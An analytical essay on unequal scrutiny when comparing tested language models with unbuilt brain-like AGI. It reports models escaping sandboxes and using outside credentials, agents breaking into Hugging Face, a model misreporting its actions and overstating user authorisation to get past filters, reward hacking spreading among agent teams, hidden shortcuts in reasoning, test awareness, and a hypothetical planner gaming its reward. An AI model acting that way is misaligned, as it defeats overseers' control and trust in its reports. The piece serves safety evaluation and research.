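# Unequal scrutiny in comparisons of language models with unbuilt brain-like AI

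## The two kinds of system and the unequal evidence about them

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text and then train further to act as an assistant or agent. Brain-like artificial general intelligence (brain-like AGI) is a proposed kind of AI that would achieve at least the breadth of human ability by learning and making decisions on the same principles as the human brain. Companies sell language models and researchers test them, but nobody has built a brain-like AGI. Anyone comparing the safety of the two therefore has test results and user complaints for language models, but only descriptions of a design for brain-like AGI.

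Google trained its chatbot Gemini to be more accurate and inclusive, and in early 2024 it gave users pictures of black Vikings, a woman as pope and a black George Washington. *Nirvana AI Governance* (Zhang, 2025) gives the episode as a case of human correction backfiring. AMI Labs, a company that the computer scientist Yann LeCun co-founded to build a different kind of AI, describes the systems it is working towards as "controllable and safe". That description is a statement of intent, and customers have not yet had a finished system in which to find faults. A table that set it beside the Gemini pictures would therefore seem to compare a system that has a fault with one that has none.

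### How developers make a language model

Most of the training is pretraining. The network processes a very large body of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A training algorithm then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The goal is to minimize the sum of −log p(next token | all previous tokens) over the whole body of text.

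In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, points out that a pretrained network's prediction is also its action. A person who watches a stranger take up skateboarding learns something about the stranger but may not want to copy him. A network that has learned to expect the letter "a" prints "a" without having to want to. Byrnes calls this imitative learning, and he thinks nothing in the brain works that way.

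A network fresh from pretraining continues text, which is not the same as answering questions helpfully. So developers next train it on preferences. People, or another AI model, judge its answers, and those judgements become a numerical score. Reinforcement learning (RL), which is training in which a system learns to choose actions that earn more of a numerical reward, then shifts the weights towards answers that score well. Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the pretrained network, so that the quantity to maximise is

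E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r is the score, π₀ and π are the network's output probabilities before and after this training, KL is a standard measure of how far apart they are, and β sets the price of drifting. The raters' own views get into the product along the way. Zhang quotes OpenAI researchers who conceded that their contractors' beliefs and cultural backgrounds could affect some of the ratings.

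The other kind of further training uses tasks that a computer can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or code that must pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, and the checker rewards those that pass, whatever method the model used. Byrnes connects this stage with reports from heavy users that recent models lie and cheat more than the previous generation.

Byrnes's whole contrast between language models and brain-like AGI rests on how much of the finished model comes from each stage of training. He estimates that 99 percent of a language model's competence comes from imitation, and illustrates this with a hard mathematical proof. An untrained network might produce the proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. That might rise to 0.1 percent after pretraining, 1 percent after preference training, and 30 percent after training on checkable tasks. He says these numbers are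 a guess. They imply a share of 95 percent rather than 99, because pretraining contributes 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten.

That is still nearly all of it, but counting in factors of ten favors pretraining. For somebody who needs the proof, the step from 1 percent to 30 percent is what makes the model worth using. In support of his view, Byrnes also argues that the later stages change the weights much less than pretraining does. He concedes that the rule of thumb could fail if developers scale up training on checkable tasks far enough, and says that he should then worry more about language models.

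### Brain-like AGI in Byrnes's sense

According to Byrnes, humans and societies of humans invented language, science and technology from scratch, and some set of algorithmic tricks in the brain made that possible. A brain-like AGI would be a machine that does the same kinds of thing using the same tricks. He describes it as a yet-to-be-invented form of actor-critic, model-based reinforcement learning.

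Reinforcement learning means the same here as it does for language models, but here it is the source of everything the system does, whereas it is used to adjust a language model late in its training. The reward comes from a reward function, the rule or code that assigns it. "Model-based" means that the system learns to predict what would follow from its actions and uses those predictions to compare plans before it acts. The term is unrelated to language models.

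"Actor-critic" names a division of labour. The actor chooses what to do, and the critic estimates how much reward lies ahead. In the textbook version, after each step the algorithm works out how wrong the critic was:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) and V(s′) are the critic's estimates for the situations before and after the step. The reward received is r, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant reward count for less. When δ is positive, the result was better than the critic's estimate, so the algorithm raises the estimate for situations like s and makes the actor more likely to repeat the choice.

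MuZero, which the AI company DeepMind trained to play Go, chess and Atari games, is an existing relative of this design. Byrnes thinks brain-like AGI would have more in common with MuZero than with a language model where safety is concerned. In *A new version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” is out!* he uses MuZero to show that such a system's motives come from its reward function. If that function always returned zero, MuZero would make random moves forever. A pretrained language model, by contrast, writes fluent sentences without having received any reward.

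Byrnes bases his account of what would supply the reward in a brain-like machine on a theory of the brain, which he sets out in *Two subsystems: Learning & Steering*, part of the same series. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which learns from scratch, and a steering subsystem, which does not. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and takes up more than 90 percent of the brain's volume. Its parameters start out random, so its early output is useless (a twitch, say), and experience gradually tunes them. The steering subsystem is essentially the hypothalamus and brainstem. It produces the reward signals, along with reactions that the genome specifies directly, such as goosebumps in the cold. In an example Byrnes admits is oversimplified, a squirrel's cortex and a human cortex may run similar learning algorithms, but the squirrel's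 brainstem rewards burying nuts and the human's rewards gaining status.

In the theory, the steering subsystem has no direct access to the concepts that the learning subsystem forms, which makes the engineering problem much harder than it sounds. For example, a mouse flees from an expanding dark blob overhead, which is often a bird, and the circuit for this has its own crude visual processing in the brainstem. The circuit can't rely on the visual cortex, because the cortex learns from scratch and the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will represent birds. A programmer who wanted to reward kindness would face the same obstacle, because the reward code has to exist before the machine has any concept of kindness for the code to refer to.

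The programmer would also be free to reward something else. Byrnes describes a "reward function slot" in the source code and sorts the drives that might fill it into three groups. The first contains drives that are probably necessary for intelligence to develop, with curiosity as his main candidate. The second contains the other human drives, including the social instincts behind sympathy and guilt. The third contains anything else a developer might invent, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance. He expects developers to include the necessary drives and their own inventions, but to leave out the social instincts unless someone works out how those operate and persuades developers to include them. "Brain-like" AGI therefore means a machine that learns as a brain does, and it need not have human motives.

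Neuroscientists and psychologists don't agree on the underlying theory. Byrnes counts many connectionist computational neuroscientists as likely supporters of the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. He lists most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, as opponents because they hold that evolution gave the cortex specialised modules. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* treats Byrnes's two-subsystem account as a remarkable synthesis of the literature. Even if the synthesis is good, nobody has yet invented the brain-like AI.

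In the series' opening post, *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, Byrnes defines brain-like AI to exclude whole brain emulation, which would copy a particular brain into software. Brain-like AI doesn't have to be conscious, and it doesn't need spiking neurons (simulated cells that communicate in pulses, as real ones do) or any other low-level biological detail. Having such details isn't enough to make a network brain-like. He expects people to write the learning algorithms rather than find them through an evolutionary search.

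He does require brain-like algorithms to be competent, writing that they are "by definition" capable of every intelligent behaviour that humans and human societies show. This is reasonable if the aim is to ask what would happen if somebody built a brain-like AGI. But it makes the comparison unequal even before safety comes up, because a language model's ability has to be shown in tests, while a brain-like AGI's is assumed.

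### LeCun, Hawkins and the state of construction

Writers who discuss AI systems other than language models often mean a different design from Byrnes's, and two of these designs are similar enough to his to be confused with it.

LeCun calls his approach objective-driven AI. It centres on a world model, a network that learns to predict how a situation will develop. AMI's version turns video or other sensor data into an abstract summary that leaves out unpredictable detail, then predicts the next summary rather than every pixel. Given a goal, the system would use the world model to forecast the results of different sequences of actions and choose a sequence that reaches the goal within certain guardrails. LeCun told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that acting intelligently requires predicting the consequences of one's actions and that language models cannot do this, though he makes an exception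 for coding and mathematics. Both LeCun's system and Byrnes's would plan with a learned model, but Byrnes's would acquire its desires through a lifetime of reward, while LeCun's would receive objectives from its operators.

Jeff Hawkins, a computer engineer turned neuroscientist, wants to build intelligent machines on the principles of the neocortex, the large folded outer part of the brain. Like Byrnes, he divides the brain into an "old brain" and a "new brain", and Byrnes regards the division as similar to his own apart from the evolutionary story that comes with it. But Hawkins argues that catastrophic accidents with AGI are not a risk, while Byrnes thinks they are the likely outcome. Their disagreement suggests that this division of the brain is not enough to determine whether AGI would be dangerous.

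None of the three proposals exists as a finished system. LeCun's has produced the most results so far. V-JEPA 2, a video-trained world model along his lines, has a version for robots that its developers trained further on less than 62 hours of robot video. According to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, they then ran it on robot arms in two laboratories without collecting any data from the robots there, and it picked up and placed objects by planning towards a picture of the desired result. This is a real result, but it is a long way from a general agent whose safety anyone could measure. Metavert's *World Labs vs Ami Labs* reports that AMI raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 and, early that year, had not yet released a product. In July LeCun explained at the RAISE conference why he had left Meta to build world models. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) presents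 his remarks as a bet on the future.

Byrnes counts Hawkins among the researchers explicitly trying to invent AGI, but Hawkins's work has not produced a neocortex-based machine with anything like human breadth. No existing system belongs to Byrnes's own category, brain-like AGI, though there are related ones such as MuZero. Byrnes forecasts that a superintelligent brain-like AGI will arrive in 5 to 25 years, or maybe more, or maybe less.

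### Unequal scrutiny and the nirvana approach

Unequal scrutiny means judging one option by its tested behaviour and the other by its description, then comparing the results as if they were alike. The evidence is unavoidably unequal, because nobody can test a machine that doesn't exist, and anyone who has to plan now must reason from designs. The mistake is to treat the lack of test results for the unbuilt system as a finding about it.

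Every released language model accumulates a record of embarrassing failures. An unbuilt brain-like system has no such record, so people comparing the two have to assume how it would behave, and their assumptions determine which system the comparison favors. Some assume it would work as its designers hope, which makes it look safer than the evidence warrants. For example, VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world* quotes an interview in which LeCun says that "by construction" such systems can only accomplish the goals people give them.

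Others assume the worst outcome that the design seems to permit, which makes the unbuilt system look more dangerous. Testers usually examine a language model after its developers have added mitigations, meaning anything that reduces a known fault. The imaginary system has none, since no engineers have yet had occasion to fix it. Byrnes's comparison follows this pattern. He accepts that the apparent niceness of Claude, Anthropic's language model, is some evidence in favour of current language models. He predicts that brain-like AGI will be callously indifferent to human life unless someone invents new techniques for alignment, which is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend.

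He states that condition openly. He also argues that Claude's good behaviour wouldn't carry over, because it comes from imitating people and a brain-like AGI would not learn by imitation. This argument may well be right, but he is setting it against a record of behaviour. And if the two kinds of system differ as deeply as he believes, we can learn as little about brain-like AGI from a language model's faults as from its virtues.

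Economists have long known the hopeful version of this error, which Demsetz (1969) called the nirvana approach in *Information and Efficiency*. People who take this approach "seek to discover discrepancies between the ideal and the real" and, when they find some, conclude that the real arrangement is inefficient (passage reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint*, 2021). Demsetz wanted them to compare real arrangements with one another and to expect flaws in all of them.

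Demsetz's main example was an argument by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Arrow held that private firms invest less than the ideal amount in invention because it is risky, so government or some other body outside the profit system should finance it. Demsetz replied that whether government would do better "cannot be ascertained solely by examining the free enterprise solution". He called the assumption that it would do better the "grass is always greener" fallacy. Zhang finds the same pattern in AI policy, where people call for human oversight because machines are unreliable, without checking how reliable the humans are.

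Demsetz's reply would need little other change if language models replaced free enterprise and brain-like AGI replaced the government, but the match is not exact. The nirvana approach, as he defined it, compares a real institution with an ideal norm. A brain-like AGI is a rival design that would have its own faults if anyone built it, and its admirers need not think it perfect. The Arrow example is closer because it involves a rival. Governments existed in 1969, however, and had funded research, so a sceptic could check their record. Demsetz's remedy depends on having such a record, which an unbuilt AGI lacks. He also had no term for the opposite error, in which people reject an untried arrangement because they have compared its imagined worst case with the familiar one when it works well.

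## Tests and observation of deployed language models

Language models have a record of measured behaviour, in tests and in use, that a sceptic can check, and it has grown quickly. Most of OpenAI's safety rules date from 2023, when many of the concerns in them were still theoretical. By August 2026 the company was rewriting them, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that its unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

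### Where the record comes from

Much of the evidence about deployed language models comes from their developers. When they release a major model, they publish a system card, which Simula, in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defines as a technical report on how an AI system's makers develop, evaluate and deploy it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has 217 pages, with sections on weapons, hacking, manipulation, loss of control and specification gaming, which means earning the specified reward in a way the designers did not want. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, welcomed the length but complained that for some scores he "had no way to tell what they meant".

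Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 contains results on chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and high-stakes misalignment. To assess alignment, Anthropic runs an automated audit of the model's behaviour and monitors its own staff's use of the model. Anthropic found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

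Outsiders also test some models before release. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the evaluation groups METR and Frontier Design examined the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2. Their testing may be limited. METR received an early version that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz inferred from METR's report that it had run few tests and was relying on nearly anecdotal evidence. Once a model is released, academics can buy access like any other customer and look for faults the developer hasn't thought of.

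Other faults are discovered because something goes wrong. From July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped containment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for developers. Another got into Australia's health system database. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports both incidents. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause and the automated monitors that OpenAI introduced, which should alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they have to pause the run. Monitors like these will presumably catch problems that nobody would have noticed a year earlier.

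Developers also have legal reasons to document all this. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. But all these sources of evidence require a working system.

### Findings from 2026

In one group of tests, Anthropic puts a model in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment). Testers ran more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which the model could solve only by escaping the sandbox, and counted how often it used credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39 percent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent, Opus 5.5 in 3.3 percent, and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, in 3.1 percent.

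The gap between the last two models is only about four scenarios, too few to be meaningful. The fall from 39 percent to 3 percent amounts to more than 600 scenarios, far too many to be due to chance. Because a model that stayed inside had to fail most of its tasks, the low figure indicates that the newer models usually accepted failure rather than break out.

Researchers would need a trained agent that can use a computer, and an earlier version to compare it with, to get a figure like this for brain-like AGI. They can't use MuZero instead, because playing Go gives it no opportunity to steal passwords.

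OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it in late September. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that Astra did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the newspaper did not name them.

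Astra had also become less prone to what Jain called "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. The two changes may be connected, since an agent that keeps working has more chances to exceed its instructions, but the press reports include no failure rates that would help settle the question.

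The episode is hard to count for or against language models, because the model was deceptive but the developer found the problem and kept the model from its customers. A comparable episode with brain-like AGI would need a finished candidate, a standard for release and tests that the candidate failed. A laboratory could abandon a brain-like design today because it looked dangerous on paper, but nobody could run the machine to check whether the laboratory was right.

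The year's most detailed result comes from Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School, who studied specification gaming in teams of AI agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments whose designs and predictions he wrote down beforehand. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test had a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that recognises the test and prints the expected answer. An agent that couldn't finish the task honestly was supposed to stop and explain why.

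When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared file that showed each teammate's code from the previous round, marked "accepted" if it had passed the tests and "rejected" if not. Once an agent could see a teammate's accepted cheat, it cheated 94 percent of the time.

Part of that jump has nothing to do with teammates, since 33 percent of the agents had already cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When he gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, but only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty file cheated when he removed it from their instructions. A later experiment measured the teammate's effect more fairly. Adding one accepted cheat to a file that had none raised cheating from 44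 to 96 percent in the main model, gpt-5.6-luna, and from 17 to 58 percent in gpt-5.6-terra.

Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. Vaid had an AI reviewer read the submissions, and it approved 1 of 172 cheats. The next agents saw those cheats in the file, nearly all marked as rejected, and 59 of these 172 agents cheated anyway. He also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each network had one planted cheater and no "accepted" labels. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest.

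Vaid used six commercial models, but 16,129 of his 20,111 agents ran on gpt-5.6-luna, so this is mainly a finding about one model. Claude Opus 5.5 behaved quite differently. With an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. If its real rate of cheating in this set-up were 3.5 percent, a clean run of 84 would happen only about one time in twenty. (That treats the cases as independent, which is generous, because the same problems came up repeatedly.)

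An experiment like Vaid's on brain-like AGI would need thousands of copies of one trained agent. If the agent kept learning while it worked, as a brain does, the experimenters would have to restore it from the same saved copy before every run. Vaid found that 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure dropped to 39 percent. A fresh start is easy with a language model whose weights are fixed. The question would change for an agent that learns all the time, because it might permanently retain the bad example or the correction, and nobody can find out which without building one.

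### How the search affects the number of faults

The number of published faults is roughly the number present multiplied by the chance that somebody finds and reports each one. A long list can therefore come from a bad model or a thorough search. Somebody who tested gpt-5.6-luna only on its own would have published Vaid's 7 percent and thought the model fairly well behaved.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of trouble. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Counting only the open shortcuts would have shown a large improvement,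 when the model had mostly become harder to check. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Nobody can run that experiment on brain-like AGI yet, and it isn't clear what would replace the written reasoning. A brain-like system might plan without producing any text. In Byrnes's theory, even the machine's own reward code has no direct access to the concepts that the learning part forms. To show that the system's actions differed from its plans, researchers would need an instrument for reading the plans, a separate way to observe the actions, and a trained system on which to calibrate the instrument.

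People can form very different impressions of the same model depending on which result they read. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected its summary of Mythos 5's alignment risk from "low" to "very low". The same model left the weakened sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios. The two statements are compatible because the first is a judgement about the chance of serious harm and the second is a rate in situations that tempt the model to misbehave.

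Developers can also choose which models to compare theirs with. Mowshowitz accuses Google of comparing Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always wins. Because of problems like this, the reviewers at Simula examined the reporting itself, comparing Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four of its earlier cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. If language models are this difficult to compare with one another, a column of zeros for faults found in brain-like AGI should carry no weight. Nobody has built one, so nobody could have found its faults by testing it, however many it would have.

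A thorough search also finds favourable results. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on external tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 found no new worrying alignment properties. Mythos 5.1 later scored slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour and cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily, but it was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim that it had finished a task.

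Testing also shows which mitigations work. In one of Vaid's experiments, where the file did not label the cheat as accepted, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. After one warning from an honest agent, 12 of 80 cheated, and after two warnings, 2 did. When the file had already marked the cheat as accepted, 82 percent of agents cheated despite the warning. Engineers could act on this result by holding back the "accepted" label until the code has passed hidden tests, as Vaid suggests. There is no brain-like AGI to test, so nobody knows which mitigations it would need.

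### What the tests can miss

Every task in Vaid's experiments was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most of them he planted the first cheat, so he can't say how often a first cheat arises among agents working in a company. Claude did well in his set-up, but Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier version, copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The ranking of two developers' models may depend on the version and the details of the task.

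Models also sometimes respond that they are being tested. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that about 13 percent of the time, the model, which Anthropic released in 2025, told its testers it suspected a test or refused to answer. In one exchange, an automated auditor pressed it to agree with the auditor's politics, and it replied that it thought this was a test and would prefer honesty about what was going on.

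Anthropic's researchers then found patterns inside the network that were associated with fake or suspicious content and had grown stronger during training. When they suppressed these patterns, the model voiced suspicion much less often and in some cases misbehaved more, but it remained at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models. Its awareness of the tests therefore accounted for only part of its improvement.

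The problem has since become much larger. In November 2026 OpenAI measured how often six of its models wrote that they might be in an evaluation. On one test they did so in 57 to 83.7 percent of attempts, depending on the model. In the sessions OpenAI analysed from real use of Codex, its coding agent, the range was 4.6 to 23.5 percent, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). So the models can often tell a test from real use, and a test they recognise may not show how they would behave outside it.

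The fall from 39 percent to 3 in Anthropic's sandbox may be partly due to models behaving better when they suspect a test. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and that this makes its behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Such suspicion is unlikely to explain the whole fall, because Opus 5.5 reached almost the same figure while voicing suspicion less often. But that comparison is only weak reassurance, because a model can suspect a test without saying so.

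The people and programs that grade these tests can also be wrong. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic's evaluators are largely models from the same family as the one under test. Their agreement that a model behaved well may only reflect shared blind spots. The analysis also argues that Anthropic underestimates the model's awareness of tests. It concludes that some of the verdicts are stated with more confidence than the methods warrant, but not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. Vaid also used language models as graders, but they were not told which condition each submission came from.

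A brain-like AGI would pose most of these difficulties too. By Byrnes's definition, it could do whatever people can, including noticing when it is being tested. The first tests of such a system might be harder to interpret than today's tests of language models, particularly if it did not usually write down its suspicions that it was being tested.

Results from one model may not hold for a stronger one. Anthropic argues that a new model is safe largely by listing what has changed since the last. Mowshowitz likes this format and for now agrees that the misalignment risk of Mythos 5.2 is low, but he worries that each small change will be dismissed until the old argument is no longer credible. He also doubts that the current method would catch a sudden jump in biological weapons ability before it happened. He asks what result would have changed Anthropic's mind, which seems a fair question to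 ask before the next model is ready.

GPT-6.1 Astra was less well behaved than the version before it, even though the same company made both. Brain-like AGI would belong to a different paradigm, meaning a different family of AI systems that share a basic way of learning and choosing actions. If test results can fail to carry over from a language model to its successor, they are a poor guide to a machine that learns in another way. This applies to both Vaid's 94 percent and Anthropic's 3 percent.

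## Design arguments that make unbuilt systems look safer

An unbuilt system has no test results, so people judge it by design arguments, which are inferences about how a system would behave based on how it is meant to work. LeCun, Hawkins and some safety researchers interested in neuroscience have used such arguments to explain how a machine unlike today's language models could be safe. Critics sometimes underrate these arguments, but each one depends on a part that nobody has built.

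### LeCun's case for safety by construction

In *Objective-Driven AI*, his slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) asked for machines that are controllable and safe "By design, not by fine-tuning". In a Paris talk that Language Log transcribed, he added that developers use fine-tuning for language models.

LeCun's complaint about fine-tuning is reasonable. Developers can train a model on only so many examples, while users can ask anything. As LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss in *Learning Abstractions*, some prompts therefore always fall outside the training set, and a model that seemed clever can suddenly respond to them with nonsense. LeCun was talking about wrong answers, but safety training has the same gap. In Vaid's experiments, a single sentence about which code counts as accepted greatly changed how many agents cheated.

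An objective-driven system would depend much less on trained habits. Of all the action sequences it considered, it would choose the one whose predicted states, s₁ to s_N, had the lowest total cost:

T(s_N) + λ · [G(s₁) + G(s₂) + … + G(s_N)]

T is the task cost, which measures how far the final state is from the goal. G is the guardrail cost, which rises when a state is dangerous. LeCun's diagram has no λ, but the two costs must have some relative weight, even if it is 1. The guardrail terms are immutable, so later training can't alter them, and they apply to every predicted state, not just the last. A user can sometimes talk a language model out of its good habits, but nobody could talk this planner out of a term in its cost function.

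LeCun's claim goes beyond the strongest version of this argument. In the TIME interview *Yann LeCun*, he said that such a system "by construction, cannot produce an output that does not abide by the guardrails".

Minimising a cost doesn't guarantee that a planner will obey its guardrails. Suppose a safe plan has a task cost of 10 and no guardrail cost, while a risky plan has a task cost of 2 and a guardrail cost of 5. If λ, the weight on the guardrail cost, is 1, the planner picks the risky plan, because its total is 7 rather than 10. If λ is 2, the risky plan's total rises to 12 and the planner picks the safe one. To justify LeCun's "cannot", engineers would have to make the planner reject every plan with a predicted violation, however well it served the task. They can do this, but the planner then needs a safe fallback for when every plan fails the check.

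Even with absolute guardrails, the conclusion holds only if people write guardrails that cover what they care about, the world model predicts when a plan would break them, and all of this keeps working while the system learns. The architecture guarantees only that the planner acts on the objectives it has been given. Engineers may well meet some of the other conditions, but the design doesn't guarantee them "by construction."

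Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports LeCun's view that in the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents did exactly what people had asked of them, and the fault lay in leaky, badly designed sandboxes. If he is right, obedience to an objective did nothing to prevent the break-in, and a barrier that people had designed failed. LeCun's proposed guardrails would be inside the planner instead of around it, which should help, but people would have to design them too and could make mistakes.

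### Writing the objectives

LeCun told TIME that designing guardrails is easier than people think because it is somewhat like designing laws. But laws work partly because most people already know roughly what "harm" means and don't want to do much of it, and because courts deal with cases the legislators didn't foresee. A planner would have to rely entirely on the cost function its programmers wrote.

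*LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023) replies to LeCun's 2022 position paper, which set out the whole architecture. In that paper, behaviour comes from an "intrinsic cost" module, a fixed component that computes how much discomfort the system is in. The module might include hunger (a low battery), pain and curiosity, as well as social drives such as pleasure in human company or in seeing people happy. Byrnes collected the paper's specific remarks about the module and found brief suggestions for its contents, but no code or pseudocode.

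Byrnes argues that hunger, pain and curiosity would all work against human control. A machine that wants a charged battery has a reason to stop depending on people who might not charge it. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an agent reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off. Byrnes cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's quip that you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead. Leaving out the three drives wouldn't solve the problem, because the system may need curiosity to learn, and a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell creates the same incentive.

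The social drives are supposed to have the opposite effect. LeCun's paper doesn't explain how to build them, so Byrnes had to guess. In his version, people watch video from the robot and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, including whether nearby humans are joyful and whether any are in pain. Engineers train a network to predict the ratings, freeze it and install it in the cost module. The machine could then get nearly perfect scores by strapping people into beds and giving them heroin, so that they thanked it continually. This would be an extreme case of specification gaming, and Byrnes thinks something of this general kind is fairly likely.

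The frozen network that scores what the machine perceives and the critic that estimates a plan's future cost would both have to evaluate situations unlike any they were trained on. Like all learned components, they would make mistakes on unfamiliar input, and because the planner searches for low scores, it would tend to find the mistakes that make scores too low. If one plan in a million gets a wrongly low cost, a search through a million independent plans has a 63 percent chance of including at least one such plan, which the planner would then prefer because of the error.

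Byrnes concludes that nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost function that gives strong reason to expect a machine capable of human-level scientific research to be controllable or caring. He has worked on the problem for years. His argument doesn't prove that no such function exists, and he admits that LeCun may have had something else in mind.

In the comments on the post, a reader objected that the cost module would receive the world model's internal summaries, not raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might make the frozen network's errors less severe. But people would then have to label the machine's internal representations of scenes, which they may not be able to read. If the machine detects that someone feels physically well but is in distress, the correct label depends on which of the two it is representing.

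He also considered a defence of LeCun, that a paper setting out a vision leaves every component vague. He replied that if someone proposed to engineer a new intelligent species and wrote only a few sentences about whether it would care about people, everyone would want that settled before the work went any further.

In his later statements about guardrails, LeCun names the missing function that Byrnes wants somebody to write down, but he doesn't supply it. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton has called for machines with something like maternal instincts. Crest Africa reported that LeCun responded by calling this a simplified version of his own idea, and that he named "submission to humans" and "empathy" as guardrails.

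### Predicting when a plan would break the rules

Researchers have begun to test whether a world model can predict violations well enough, though only on small systems. *JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) tested planners on 288 simulated parking tasks, each with a car, a tractor with a trailer (which can jackknife), or a car in a photorealistic copy of a real car park. The world model was a LeWorldModel, a type LeCun helped to develop.

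In one version, an additional safety network predicted how close the vehicle would come to an obstacle, and any plan with a predicted collision received a large penalty. This penalty is very close to a guardrail cost in LeCun's sense. The vehicle still hit something, left the permitted area or jackknifed in 87 of the 288 runs. Kim and colleagues point to errors in the predicted future and in the safety network, and add that a finite penalty can't guarantee that a plan is safe.

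They then built a version with a strict check. They used 1,000 recorded drives to measure how far the predicted paths were from the actual ones, and drew a margin of that size around each prediction. The planner could keep a plan only if every position within the margin was safe and the vehicle could still come to a safe stop afterwards. This version had no violations in 288 runs, which suggests a true rate below about 1 percent on tasks like these. It also parked successfully in 82 to 99 percent of runs, depending on the task type, compared with 29 to 57 percent for the version with the penalty.

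Engineers can therefore get close to LeCun's "cannot", at least in a simulated car park. The mathematical guarantee covers less than the test results might suggest. It gives a 95 percent probability that a single plan, lasting about five or six seconds, will stay within the rules if the vehicle carries it out without replanning. It also assumes that the new situation resembles the recorded ones and that the system has located the obstacles correctly. All the dangers in these tests can be described exactly in geometrical terms. Nobody has a comparable description of deceiving a customer, and a machine that invented new technology would soon face situations unlike those in its recordings.

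Longer forecasts are also harder. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models predict whether an agent's actions would break safety rules, immediately or several actions later. The models missed many of the risky cases, and their predictions were considerably worse at longer range. LeCun's world models are a different kind of system and may do better. But any planner that relies on guardrails over days or months will need forecasts that stay accurate for that long.

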